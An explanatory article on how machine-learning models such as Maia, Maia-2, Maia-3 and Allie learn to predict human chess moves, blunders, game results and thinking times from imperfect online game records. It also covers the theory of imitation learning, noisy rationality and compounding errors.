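# Whether training on human behaviour can capture imperfect human reasoning

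## What it means to learn from imperfect human behaviour

Machine-learning systems often learn from records of human behaviour. Chess programs train on games people played online, driving systems on how people steer, and language models on text and ratings from people. These people make mistakes, run out of time, and disagree with each other and with their own earlier choices, so the records reflect both what they were trying to do and how they fell short. Researchers who build imitators, infer goals from behaviour, or train systems on human feedback all face the question of how much of human reasoning, including its faults, a system can recover from such records.

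Suppose a player in a three-minute game on Lichess, a free chess website, has eight seconds left. She moves a knight that was shielding her queen from an enemy rook, and the rook takes the queen. Lichess records the position, the move, both players' ratings, the result and the time left on the clock. Once a player has fewer than ten seconds left, it records the time to a hundredth of a second, according to Lichess' *A better game clock history*. The record doesn't show whether she forgot the rook or never looked.

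Mistakes of this sort are common. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, scored online moves with a chess engine, a program much stronger than any human. Players with more than half their time left lost an average of 60 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) per move. Players with less than a twentieth left, such as eight seconds out of three minutes, lost an average of 136. These players short of time took 1.2 seconds per move on average and made a serious mistake in 11.6% of positions.

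What a system should learn from a chess player losing their queen by mistake depends on the system's purpose. If the aim is to predict behaviour, the system should learn to predict the mistake. A practice opponent, a coaching tool that shows learners the moves typical of their level, and a detector of computer-assisted cheating all need a model that makes the same errors as people, about as often.

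Reproducing the reasoning behind the move is harder. Two models could give the knight move the same probability for different reasons. One may have learned that such players often lose queens at that stage of a game, while the other represents a player who checks where a piece is going but not the line the move opens behind it. Their predictions would differ on an unfamiliar type of position, or on the same board with ten minutes on the clock, so measuring their accuracy on more games of the same kind cannot distinguish them.

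The aim may instead be to serve the player's goals. She wanted to win, and a useful assistant would have warned her about the rook. A system that took her recorded move at face value would wrongly conclude that she wanted to lose her queen. That conclusion is easy to reject in chess because everyone knows the goal of the game. It is harder to tell why someone signs the more expensive of two similar phone contracts, since they may have misread the price, been in a hurry, or liked the shop.

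### Chess terms

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young et al., 2020), which introduced the Maia chess models, gives three reasons for studying human decisions through chess. Computers already play better than any human, so a lack of chess ability need not limit a model of human play. Chess websites record each decision with its context. The players range from beginners to the world champion.

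Chess engines such as Stockfish choose a move by searching through possible continuations. They measure a side's advantage in centipawns, and a move's centipawn loss is how far it falls short of the engine's best move. A given loss matters less when one side is already winning easily, so McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg used the results of real games to convert engine scores into chances of winning. They call a move a blunder if it lowers the player's chance of winning by ten percentage points or more.

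A rating condenses a player's results into one number. Lichess uses a descendant of the Elo system, but researchers generally still call its ratings Elo ratings. Under Elo's formula, a player rated 200 points above her opponent is expected to score about 76% of the points. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg wrote, the average Lichess rating was 1525, and a tenth of players were above 2000. *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024), the paper on a model called Allie, places 2500 at the 99.6th percentile.

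The time control sets how long players may think. Lichess classifies a game by its starting time plus 40 times the increment, which is the number of seconds a player gains with each move. A game with ten minutes and a five-second increment therefore counts as 13 minutes 20 seconds. Bullet games give each player about a minute, and blitz games give three to eight. Rapid games start at eight minutes. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg put their upper limit at 15 minutes, while *Otter* (Tarun Kumar S, 2026), which describes a model trained only on rapid games, puts it at 25. Classical games are longer than rapid games.

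A chess model's policy is the probability it assigns to each move in a position, and its value is its estimate of the game's result from that position. The usual test of a policy is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the model's most likely move is the one the human played. No model can reach 100%, because people in the same position play different moves.

### Random error, haste and inconsistency

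People choose different moves in the same position for several reasons, and a game record doesn't distinguish between them. One reason is random error, the variation that remains when everything else is equal. For example, a player who missed the rook might have noticed it on another try with the same board and the same eight seconds.

Limited thinking time changes how people choose, but does not necessarily make their choices random. Dziwniel and Lu cite research in which players with less time relied less on calculating variations and more on recognising familiar patterns. Players who rely on recognition make particular kinds of mistakes, in positions that look safe but are not. Model builders have disagreed about the effect of time pressure. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg left out moves by players with under thirty seconds left because they regarded many as random, while Tarun Kumar S left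 out bullet and blitz games because extreme time pressure produces a different sort of move selection. The disagreement matters because a model given the clock time can learn a different way of choosing, but if moves are purely random, it can learn only how often they occur.

People are inconsistent when they contradict each other or themselves. In a given position, one player may always defend the queen while another always attacks, or the same player may prefer defence on Monday and attack on Tuesday, with equal conviction each time. A researcher needs to see the same person face the same choice repeatedly to tell a change of mind from a slip, but most chess positions occur only once. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg could study shared mistakes only by collecting positions that had come up more than ten times, almost all of which were in the opening or late in the game. They asked whether more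 than a tenth of the players had blundered in each position, which describes the population but doesn't show how consistent any one player is.

### Imitation, reward inference and reward models

Imitation, also called behavioural cloning, is the most direct way to learn from records of human behaviour. The model receives the situation a person faced and learns to predict what she did, without needing a theory of what she wanted or why she failed.

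Reward inference, or inverse reinforcement learning, works backwards from behaviour to the reward the person was pursuing. It needs a planner, an assumption about how people turn goals into actions. A perfect planner would make nonsense of the lost queen, so researchers commonly assume noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality:

P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β · Q(s, b))

Here Q(s, a) is the expected value of action a in situation s, judged by the person's own goals, and the sum is over all available actions b. The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is 0, the person is equally likely to choose any action, and as β grows, the probability of choosing the best one approaches 1.

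Suppose the player has two moves, one with a 60% chance of winning and another, which loses her queen, with a 10% chance. The formula gives the queen loss a probability of 0.7% at β = 10 and 12% at β = 4. If the worse move lowered her chance of winning by only five percentage points, she would choose it 38% of the time at β = 10 and 45% at β = 4. The formula is appealing because it makes serious errors rarer than minor ones.

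The formula represents random errors well but other errors less well. It can represent haste if β falls as the clock runs down, but this treats a hurried player as merely less reliable, when she may be thinking in a different way. It cannot represent a mistake that someone makes every time. If a player always overlooks long diagonal moves by a bishop, the formula can fit her choices only if we assume that she dislikes what those moves achieve. More data would not show which explanation is right, because behaviour alone cannot distinguish an unusual goal from faulty planning.

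A reward model learns from judgements instead of actions. People compare two outputs, such as two answers from a chatbot, and the model learns to give the preferred one a higher score r. The standard fitting method assumes noisy rationality with two options and β set to 1, so the probability of preferring A to B is 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)). Developers then train another system to earn high scores. A rater with eight seconds for each comparison makes mistakes much as the chess player does, and the second system learns those mistakes through the scores.

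Reward inference and reward models are meant to serve people's goals, and imitation is meant to predict behaviour. None of these methods requires a model to reason as people do. If a model comes to reason that way, it is because human-like reasoning happened to be a good way to fit the data.

### What the imitation loss reproduces

Imitation usually trains a model to minimise the negative log-probability of the recorded actions:

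L(θ) = − Σ_i log p_θ(a_i | x_i)

Here x_i is the input for decision i, a_i is what the person did, and θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. Zhang and colleagues used this loss to train Allie's move predictions, and language models learn to predict the next word with the same loss.

The loss is higher when a model gives low probability to something that happened, and mistakes count like any other action. Suppose 100 players face the same position and 12 of them lose the queen. A model that gives losing the queen a probability of 12% has an average loss of 0.37 (using natural logarithms). A model that overestimates the players' skill and puts the probability at 1% has an average loss of 0.56, because each of the 12 mistakes adds a large loss. At 50%, the average loss is 0.69.

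This holds in general. Write p(a | x) for the true frequency of human actions given an input and q(a | x) for the model's prediction. The expected loss at x is

− Σ_a p(a | x) log q(a | x) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

The entropy H(p) measures how much people vary and does not depend on the model. The divergence KL(p ‖ q) is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so with enough data and capacity, the best predictor reproduces the human distribution exactly, including the blunders. To behave like the population, the model must also sample its moves from that distribution. If it always plays the most likely move, it never loses the queen in this position.

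*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives a version for limited data. It assumes that the training procedure picks from N candidate policies, one of which is the demonstrator's own. After training on n recorded episodes, with probability at least 1 − δ, the model's episodes differ from the demonstrator's by at most 2 log(N/δ)/n in squared Hellinger distance, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The bound holds even if the demonstrator acts at random or performs badly.

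All of this is relative to the input x. Suppose the model receives the board but not the clock, written z. The best it can do is then an average:

p(a | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · p(a | x, z)

Suppose 80 of the hundred players had plenty of time and 5% of them lost the queen, while the other 20 were in a time scramble and 40% of them lost it. That makes four losses plus eight, so the ideal model without a clock predicts a 12% chance for everybody, which is too high for the calm players and far too low for the hurried ones. Dziwniel and Lu observed such averaging in a real model without a clock. Training on more games does not help, because 12% is already the correct prediction from the information the model has. The board can provide some information about the clock, since scrambles tend to come late in games, and the model will use it, but it has no access to the rest.

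The player's identity is another such variable. If twelve out of a hundred players always lose the queen here, p(a | x) is the same as if all hundred each lose it 12% of the time. Even a model that fits this probability perfectly therefore doesn't distinguish between the two populations.

### Situations the data do not cover

The guarantee above covers situations that resemble the training data. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model learned in and those it has to act in.

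Sometimes a model is used under different conditions from those in its training data. The Maia training data exclude bullet games and, in the remaining games, all moves after either player has fallen below thirty seconds, so the eight-second queen loss could not appear there. Maia's prediction for that position is an extrapolation from players who had more time. Zhang and colleagues point out that careful play at slow time controls is also harder to learn, because the vast majority of online games are fast.

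A model can also cause the shift itself. After a small mistake, it can reach a situation its demonstrators never met, do worse there, and drift further. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound on the extra cost. In its setting, a task lasts T steps, each step costs at most 1, and the model departs from its demonstrator with probability ε per step, measured on the situations the demonstrator met. If the first departure ruins every step after it, a departure at step t adds a cost of up to T − t + 1. Summing over all steps gives at most εT(T + 1)/2, which grows with the square of T. The paper's theorem bounds the extra cost by εT².

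For a task of 40 steps and an error rate of 1%, the average would be 0.4 errors if no error led to others. The sum above allows up to 8.2 errors, and the theorem allows up to 16. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a known example that shows such growth can happen, a sequence task in which the model trains with the correct previous output as its input but must later rely on its own. Their formula gives 6.4 expected mistakes with these numbers. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the squared term to the learner's inability to recover from a mistake.

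The extra loss grows more slowly when the learner can recover from mistakes. Ross and colleagues showed that it is at most uTε, where ε is the learner's error rate in the situations it reaches itself and u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over afterwards. In their method, DAgger, the learner acts, an expert labels each situation it reaches with the action they would have taken, and the learner trains again on the enlarged dataset. Nobody can do this with an archive of old games, because the players are not available to label new positions.

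An archive of imperfect chess games has one advantage over flawless demonstrations. People who lose a queen often play on, so the data include the moves they make a queen down. A model that makes the mistakes people make should therefore mostly reach positions that people have also reached. The risk is that it makes mistakes no human makes, which could lead to positions the data don't cover. This argument is plausible, but it is not a measured result.

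Foster and colleagues found that part of the squared growth came from the older analysis and the loss it assumed. If a model is trained with the log-probability loss, shares one set of parameters across all steps, and learns from a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same situation, its shortfall in reward is at most 8R log(2N/δ)/n, where R is the range of the total reward. If rewards accumulate at every step, R grows in proportion to T, and so does the bound. In chess, the only reward is the final result, so R stays fixed however long the game lasts.

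The guarantee weakens when demonstrators vary in how they act, as human players do. The shortfall may then shrink only in proportion to 1/√n, so that halving it takes four times as many games instead of twice as many. When rewards accumulate step by step, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of T. It grows only in proportion to T if no single action changes the expected outcome by more than a fixed amount. Losing a queen can turn a win into a defeat, but when the only reward is the game's final result, the number of games needed still does not depend on their length.

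How errors compound also depends on the kind of action. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that, in the worst case, errors can grow exponentially with the length of a task when actions are continuous, as in steering a robot arm. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes compounding as less severe when the learner chooses from a discrete set of actions, as in chess.

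The milder results for imitation also assume that the model can represent the demonstrator's policy. Foster and colleagues ensured this in their experiments by training neural networks to imitate others of the same design. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the shortfall then did not grow significantly with longer episodes. A human player's policy, however, may be one the model cannot represent. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that in such cases the log-probability loss can multiply the unavoidable mismatch by a factor that grows with the length of the task. This applies to a chess model that cannot see the clock, because it cannot represent a policy that plays differently with three minutes left than with eight seconds.

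## Maia: predicting the moves and mistakes of chess players

The usual way to make a computer play like a weak human is to handicap a strong engine. Chess websites mostly do this by limiting how far ahead the engine searches, which gives amateurs an opponent they can beat. But an engine that loses as often as a beginner may not make the moves a beginner would, and McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg began their 2020 study by measuring the difference.

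### Weakened engines as models of people

The nine test sets came from Lichess games, one set for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900. Each set drew on 10,000 games between players in the same band. The sets exclude the first ten plies of each game (a ply is one move by one player), because many players memorise their openings. They also exclude moves by players with under 30 seconds left. That left about 500,000 positions per set.

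They then tested Stockfish at 15 different depth limits. It matched the human move in 33% to 41% of positions, and every version predicted strong players better than weak ones. At depth 15, the deepest they tried, the match rate was five percentage points higher for players rated 1900 than for players rated 1100. The depth 15 version was also the best predictor at almost every rating level, including for players much weaker than it.

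Accuracy did not fall steadily as the handicap grew. The best scores were 41.1% at depth 15, 35.4% at depth 5 and 39.1% at depth 1. CSSLab, the Toronto research group behind Maia, compares weakened Stockfish to ordinary Stockfish with a lot of noise mixed in. A likely reason is that a shallow search is reliable up to its depth limit and doesn't look beyond it, whereas a beginner can overlook a capture one move away while pursuing a plan ten moves long.

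The second engine was Leela Chess Zero, an open-source version of DeepMind's AlphaZero. Such engines learn by playing against themselves. A neural network supplies a policy and a value for each position, and a search uses both to decide which continuations to explore. The network then learns to predict the moves the search chose. Commentators had found the play of these engines more human than Stockfish's. The network starts from random play, so its earlier versions provide a series of weaker opponents.

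The best of eight Leela versions matched 46% of human moves, more than any version of Stockfish, but its accuracy hardly varied with the player's rating. One mid-strength version matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900, so it modelled beginners no better than experts.

### Training on human games

Maia uses the same kind of network as AlphaZero, but learns to predict the moves people played. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained nine models, each on 12 million games from one rating band. Each model receives the position and the twelve plies before it, and outputs a probability for every legal move and a prediction of the game's result.

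Maia also does not use search. When the researchers added a small search of ten exploratory passes, accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. Search makes the model less likely to choose moves that fail under examination, but people often play such moves. Including the recent moves in the model's input raised accuracy by about 3 points.

Each model predicted moves most accurately for players close to the band it had trained on, usually one band higher. Maia 1100 peaked at 50.8% on players in the 1200 band, Maia 1500 at 52.2% on the 1700 band, and Maia 1900 at 52.9% on its own band. The lowest accuracy within this range was 46%, when Maia 1900 predicted the moves of players rated 1100, and no engine had scored higher than that at any level.

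CSSLab takes these peaks as evidence that weaker players differ from stronger ones in more than how often they blunder at random. If weaker players made the same good moves and only blundered at random more often, the most likely move in a position would be the same at every level, and every model's accuracy would rise with the strength of the players. The noisy-rationality formula implies the same if all players share the same values Q and differ only in β, because the best move is then the most likely one for any β above zero.

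Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 predicted the same move in only 65% of positions. Separately trained networks disagree partly by chance, but models trained on players 200 rating points apart agreed in 77% to 79% of positions, so chance is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement between Maia 1100 and Maia 1900. Players at a given level therefore seem to share some mistakes. These results do not show whether those mistakes come from faulty calculation, habit or bad advice.

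### Predicting blunders

All the models predicted good moves better than bad ones, but Maia was more accurate than Leela across almost the whole range of move quality. CSSLab reports that even when a player makes a blunder such as giving away a queen, Maia predicts the exact mistake more than a quarter of the time.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also trained separate networks to predict whether a player's next move would be a blunder, but not which move it would be. They used games that already had Stockfish evaluations, about a tenth of the total. The training set had 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves. The test set had 9 million of each, so random guessing would be right half the time. One version of the task supplied only the board. The other added information a spectator could have, such as the players' ratings, the share of time each had left, and the engine's evaluation.

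| Method | Board only | Board and game information |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 56.4% | 63.0% |
| Fully connected neural network | 62.9% | 66.0% |
| Residual convolutional network, similar to AlphaZero's | 67.7% | 71.7% |

The best score would look less impressive in a real game, where most moves are not blunders. Suppose one move in ten is a blunder and the network classifies both blunders and other moves correctly 71.7% of the time. In 1,000 positions, it would correctly flag 72 blunders and raise 255 false alarms, so only 22% of its warnings would be right.

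Shared mistakes were easier to predict than individual ones. On frequently repeated positions, a residual network was 75.3% accurate at predicting whether more than a tenth of players had blundered, and a deeper one was 76.9% accurate. The researchers suggest that grouping decisions removes some of the noise in individual choices, although the comparison is inexact because few of these positions come from the middle of a game.

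In principle, Maia itself could forecast blunders. Adding up the probabilities it gives to all the blundering moves in a position yields the chance of a blunder:

P(blunder | x) = Σ_{a ∈ B(x)} p(a | x)

Here B(x) is the set of moves that an engine classifies as blunders. If Maia matched human frequencies exactly, no other forecast from the same inputs could do better on average. The specialised networks did far better at this task than the researchers' move-prediction models. Part of that advantage may come from their extra inputs, but the result also suggests that a model can often predict the right move without assigning accurate probabilities to the wrong ones.

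### Maia-2: one model for all ratings

Because the nine Maia models learned separately, their predictions could change erratically from one level to the next. In one puzzle with a checkmate in one move, Maia 1100 found the mate and Maia 1700 missed it. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with one that takes both players' ratings as inputs.

Maia-2 sorts ratings into eleven categories, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, and learns a vector of numbers for each. Convolutional layers turn the board into a set of features. Attention layers then combine these features, and the rating vectors change how much weight each feature receives. *Playing Dumb* (2026), a study of how Maia-2 simulates weaker players, points out that the final layer, which converts the result into moves, is the same for every rating. Any difference between a simulated beginner and a simulated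 expert must therefore arise before that layer.

On positions from the original Maia tests, Maia-2 averaged 53.3% accuracy across three skill groups, against 51.4% for the best single Maia model. Tang and colleagues attribute 73% of that gain to the new design, because a Maia-2 trained on the original source data reached 52.7%. But that version still had more usable games than the original Maia, because the new design could also learn from games between players of unequal strength, which the old one discarded. Using the best of the three tested Maia models for each skill group raises Maia's average to 52.4%, less than a point behind Maia-2.

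The larger change was in consistency. Tang and colleagues found that the probability of the correct move rose at every step up the rating scale in about 1% of positions with the old models and 27% with Maia-2. In the checkmate puzzle, Maia-2's probability for the mating move rose from 22% at 1100 to 45% at 1900. This smoothness makes Maia-2 a more plausible model of how people improve, but its training objective compares players at different ratings rather than following individuals as they get better.

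Changing the player's rating altered Maia-2's predicted move in at most 22% of positions. The separate Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 models had disagreed in 35%, which suggests that some of their disagreement came from chance differences in training. Maia-2's differences are clearer evidence of level-specific play because they come from a single network.

Tang and colleagues also examined the network's internal representations using probes, simple linear models that estimate a quantity from a network's intermediate activations. After the attention layers, probes recovered Stockfish's evaluation of the position better when the rating input was higher. They recovered it better still before those layers, where the ratings have not yet entered the network. The researchers suggest that the attention layers may be adjusting for the imperfections of human players.

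If so, Maia-2 first forms a fairly good assessment of the position and then loses some of it before choosing a beginner's move, whereas a beginner never forms that assessment. The probes cannot establish this, because a network may contain information that it doesn't use to choose a move. Still, the probe results are a reason not to infer human-like reasoning from human-like moves.

### Maia-3 and the rise to 57.1%

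*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3 and compared all three generations of Maia on 884,049 positions that Zhang and colleagues had assembled from Lichess blitz games played in 2022. The original Maia, using whichever of its models was nearest to the player's rating, matched 51.6% of moves. Maia-2 matched 52.0% and Maia-3 matched 57.1%. *Matilda* (2026), which builds on Maia-3 to model strong players and specific individuals, calls Maia-3 the most accurate predictor of human moves to date.

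Maia-3 is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and it treats the 64 squares of the board as 64 separate units. Attention lets each square draw information from the others, but the network needs to know how the squares are related. Distance is a poor guide in chess, where a bishop can cross the whole board along a diagonal but can never reach the square directly in front of it. Monroe and colleagues therefore added a term that depends on the position:

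score(i, j) = q_i · k_j / √d + b_ij(position)

The first term is ordinary attention, in which the vector q_i represents the kind of information relevant to square i, k_j represents the kind square j offers, and d is the number of entries in each vector. The second term, called Geometric Attention Bias, adjusts the strength of the link between the two squares according to the whole board. The output also uses pairs of squares, and the model scores each move by its starting and destination squares.

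Maia-3 also represents players' ratings differently from Maia-2. Maia-2 grouped ratings into categories because Tang and colleagues expected behaviour to change unevenly with rating. Maia-3 blends two learned vectors, one for a rating of 0 and one for 5000, so a player rated 1000 is represented by 80% of the first and 20% of the second. Later layers can still turn this smooth input into uneven changes in behaviour. Maia-3 can also distinguish a player rated 2100 from one rated 2700, whom Maia-2 puts in the same category.

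Maia-3 receives the seven previous positions as well as the current one. Tang and colleagues had dropped this history from Maia-2 because they judged that it had little influence on human decisions. Monroe and colleagues tested its effect on a small version of Maia-3 with 5 million parameters, which scored 54.0% without history and 55.4% with it. Extending the history to 31 positions did not significantly improve the score.

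These experiments show roughly where the five-point gain over Maia-2 came from. The small model without history was 2.0 points ahead, history added 1.4, and enlarging the network to 79 million parameters added the last 1.7. The first 2.0 points combine the effects of the new architecture and new training data. The geometric term accounts for some of them, since replacing it with simpler ways of encoding position lowered the small model's score by 0.7 to 0.8 points.

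The comparison may be slightly unfair to the older models. Monroe and colleagues list the original Maia as running without history, although the 2020 study found that including recent moves added about 3 points. Maia-2, as first described, learned only from rapid games, while the shared test uses blitz games. This second mismatch seems to matter little. In *ChessMimic*, Johnson (2026) ran a blitz version of Maia-2 on a reconstruction containing 96% of the test positions, and it scored 52.2%.

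### Why weaker players are harder to predict

Johnson also tested the models on Lichess blitz games from April 2026, taking one random position after the opening from each of nearly 4.8 million games. Accuracy rose with the players' ratings, and it rose most for the largest model.

| Player's rating | Maia-2 | Maia-3, 5 million parameters | Maia-3, 79 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1000 | 47.8% | 50.6% | 51.4% |
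| 1200–1300 | 51.4% | 54.0% | 54.9% |
| 1500–1600 | 52.7% | 55.3% | 56.5% |
| 1800–1900 | 53.9% | 57.0% | 58.5% |
| 2000–2100 | 54.2% | 58.0% | 59.9% |
| 2200 and above | 53.7% | 59.2% | 61.9% |

A shortage of data on weak players is probably not the cause, because Monroe and colleagues resampled Maia-3's training games to represent all skill levels equally. Time trouble does not fully explain the pattern either. The April games include moves made with little time left, but the 2022 test set excludes them, and Maia-2 still predicted only 46.6% of moves by players rated below 1000 in Johnson's reconstruction of that set.

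Part of the explanation is that strong players tend to choose the same good moves, so knowledge of chess is enough to predict many of their choices. Stockfish predicted the moves of stronger players better than those of weaker players, even though it had learned nothing about people. A beginner may play any of several inferior moves, so knowing the best move helps less in predicting their choice.

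Monroe and colleagues add that weak players are inconsistent. In their account, beginners' play is simple enough for a small network to learn most of its patterns, but so variable that prediction accuracy levels off at around 50%. Strong play is more consistent but harder to model, so enlarging the network helps more. Johnson's figures fit this account. Going from 5 million to 79 million parameters raised accuracy by 0.9 points for players rated below 1000 and by 2.7 points for those rated above 2200.

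A plateau does not prove that the remaining variation is random, though. For a given input x, the highest possible accuracy is the share of people who play the most popular move, averaged over positions:

A_max = E_x[max_a p(a | x)]

Suppose half the players in a given position attack 80% of the time and defend otherwise, and the other half do the reverse. A model of any size could predict at most 50% of their moves correctly if it couldn't tell the two groups apart, but 80% if it could. Each player is fairly consistent, and the apparent randomness comes mostly from pooling them.

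Monroe and colleagues found that including earlier positions improved predictions most for low-rated players, probably because those positions reveal something about the person. This suggests that some of what seemed random without those positions was predictable. It is unknown how much more would become predictable with further information about each player.

An earlier paper, *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025), used n-gram models, which predict a move from the short sequence of moves before it, for seven skill groups. The models did worst on the weakest and strongest groups, and the paper attributes this mainly to the players' irregularity. But Maia-3 predicts strong players best of all, so for them at least, the limitation was probably the n-gram models rather than the players. The same could be partly true of beginners.

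### Which moves the filters removed

All three generations of Maia exclude some fast play, and the exclusions apply to training as well as testing.

| Model | Training | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Maia | Blitz and slower games, with nothing after either player falls below 30 seconds | Blitz and slower games, without the first ten plies or moves by a player with under 30 seconds |
| Maia-2 | Rapid games, without the first ten plies or positions where either player has under 30 seconds | The same filters in its own tests, and blitz in the shared test |
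| Maia-3 | Blitz games, including openings, with nothing after a player falls below 30 seconds | Blitz games, without openings or anything after a player falls below 30 seconds |

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg left out bullet games because players in them often care more about not running out of time than about playing well. Tang and colleagues used only one time control, partly because Lichess keeps a separate rating for each. They note that an 1800 rating in rapid indicates a significantly weaker player than 1800 in blitz. The original Maia had pooled these ratings, so its rating bands mixed players of different strengths.

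The 30-second cutoff also applies to the tests, so the 57.1% on the shared set doesn't measure how well Maia-3 predicts moves made in a time scramble. Johnson's April test has no such cutoff, so it includes some moves made under conditions missing from Maia-3's training, and Maia-3 has to predict them without knowing how much time was left.

The cutoff is also crude. Thirty seconds is a sixth of the starting time in a three-minute game but a twentieth in a ten-minute one. In the training data for the original Maia, the cutoff also removed moves by players who were not in a hurry. If one player had two minutes left and her opponent had 29 seconds, the rest of the game was discarded for both.

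## Allie: learning the value of positions and human thinking time

A chess player chooses moves, but also judges who is winning, decides how long to think, and may resign. Zhang and colleagues built Allie to predict all of this behaviour from game records. Maia had already predicted results as well as moves, but Allie also predicts thinking times. It uses its predictions of results and thinking times to control a search that looks further ahead where people would think longer. Its games against human opponents test what imitation can achieve alone and what search adds.

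### Games as sequences of tokens

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts each token from those before it. Allie does the same with chess games. Its vocabulary has 1,968 move tokens, each defined by the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches. Tokens for the players' ratings and the time control come before the first move, and a token for how the game ended comes after the last. Each rating token blends two learned vectors, one for 500 and one for 3000, a method that Maia-3 later adopted. Resignation also has a token, so Allie can predict it the same way it predicts a move.

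The sequence does not include the board, so Allie has to reconstruct the position from the moves. Zhang and colleagues tested whether it had learned the rules by counting how often its most likely move was legal. In human games, this was 100% of the time, after rounding. They also generated games of random legal moves, which reach positions that people rarely see. In these games, the most likely move was legal 99.9% of the time, and 96.6% of the time when the king was in check and few moves were allowed. Allie had therefore learned to apply the rules well, though not perfectly, in games unlike those it trained on.

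The network has 355 million parameters and the same design as GPT-2 medium, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Zhang and colleagues started from GPT-2's trained weights and replaced only the vectors for its vocabulary. They cite earlier work in which weights trained on language helped with tasks unrelated to language. Their experiments do not include a version that starts from random weights, so it is unclear how much GPT-2's weights helped.

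Allie then trained on 91 million blitz games (6.6 billion tokens) played by people on Lichess in 2022. Most Lichess games involve weaker players, so Zhang and colleagues removed games until each 100-point rating band had roughly the same number. Training went through the data about 40 times. Unlike Maia's training data, these games include moves made in time trouble, but the test set leaves out moves by players with under 30 seconds left.

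On that test, Allie's most likely move matched the human move 55.7% of the time, against 51.6% for the nearest Maia model. Some of the difference is due to Maia's much smaller networks, according to the published version of the paper. GPT-3.5, a general language model from OpenAI, reached 53.7% when given the same games as text. Zhang and colleagues warn against reading much into that figure, because GPT-3.5 is far larger and may have seen a great deal of chess during training.

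### Three predictions and one loss

From each position, Allie predicts the next move, the time a person would take to choose it, and the game's result. The three predictions come from separate final layers on top of the same network, and all three contribute to one loss:

L(θ) = Σ_games Σ_i [ − log p_θ(m_i | m_<i) + (t_θ(m_<i) − t_i)² + (v_θ(m_<i) − v)² ]

Here m_i is the i-th move, m_<i is everything before it, t_i is the time the player spent on it, and v is the result (1 if White won, 0 for a draw and −1 if Black won). Zhang and colleagues rescaled the thinking times to have a variance of 1 and weighted the three terms equally.

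The first term is the usual imitation loss, which is lowest when the model reproduces the whole distribution of human moves. The other two terms are squared errors, which are lowest when the model predicts the average. Allie therefore learns the distribution of moves but only the average thinking time and the average result.

### Value learned from game results

In Allie's training data, every position in a game has the same label, the final result. No label marks which moves were mistakes, and the result is weak evidence about any one move. If a player loses her queen on move 20 and resigns on move 35, the 19 good moves before the mistake are also labelled as a loss.

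The information appears only when the model averages over many games. With enough data, the best prediction from input x is

v*(x) = P(White wins | x) − P(Black wins | x)

Suppose White is a queen down in 100 similar positions, and wins 10 of the games, draws 10 and loses 80. The best prediction is then −0.7. White and Black win about equally often from the positions just before White loses the queen, so those positions have a value near 0. The drop from 0 to −0.7 measures how bad the mistake was, even though no label marked it. The prediction can serve as a reward signal for a search because it scores positions long before the game ends.

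The rules of chess define the reward, and Lichess records it for every game, so Allie only has to learn how positions relate to it. In reward inference, by contrast, a model has to infer what people want from what they do.

Zhang and colleagues compared Allie's predictions with Stockfish's evaluations after the engine had examined a million positions. They measured how strongly each correlated with the results at different stages of the game. Both correlations rose as games went on. Allie's was about as high as Stockfish's throughout and sometimes slightly higher, even though Allie had not searched. They suggest that Allie's advantage comes from using the players' ratings, which Stockfish does not.

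Stockfish evaluates a position assuming strong play by both sides, whereas Allie estimates what happens when people with the players' ratings play on. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026) studied positions that an engine rates as equal but in which one side reliably scores better in human games. Players on the side that does worse took 67% longer to choose a move than players on the side that does better. A likely reason is that the side that does worse has the harder task. An evaluation learned from human results, unlike an engine's, can reflect that difficulty.

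Allie's play became much stronger when it used its own value predictions to search. This is indirect evidence that the predictions can distinguish between two reasonable moves in the same position, which search requires. It is better evidence than a high correlation with game results, because a model could achieve that by recognising large advantages and differences in rating and still fail to tell such moves apart.

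Two other findings show the limits of learning from results. When Zhang and colleagues trained on half the games, the value prediction began to overfit towards the end of training, but the move prediction did not. This is plausible because each game provides around 70 moves to learn from but only one result. Allie is also not given the players' remaining time, and blitz players often lose on time from good positions. In Dziwniel and Lu's experiment with a different network, a model given the clock time predicted 64.9% of results correctly, compared with 60.8% for one without it.

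### Predicting how long people think

Allie's predicted thinking times had a correlation of 0.697 with the real ones, so they account for just under half of the variation (0.697² ≈ 0.49). The rest comes partly from differences between players, distractions, and the time left on the clock.

Allie tended to underestimate how long people thought when they took a long time over a move. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the uneven distribution of thinking times, since players make most blitz moves in under five seconds. Suppose nine players out of ten reply in 2 seconds and the tenth takes 30. The average is 4.8 seconds, which is far less than the tenth player's time and more than twice that of the others. A model that predicts averages will make such errors even when it has learned everything it can from the data.

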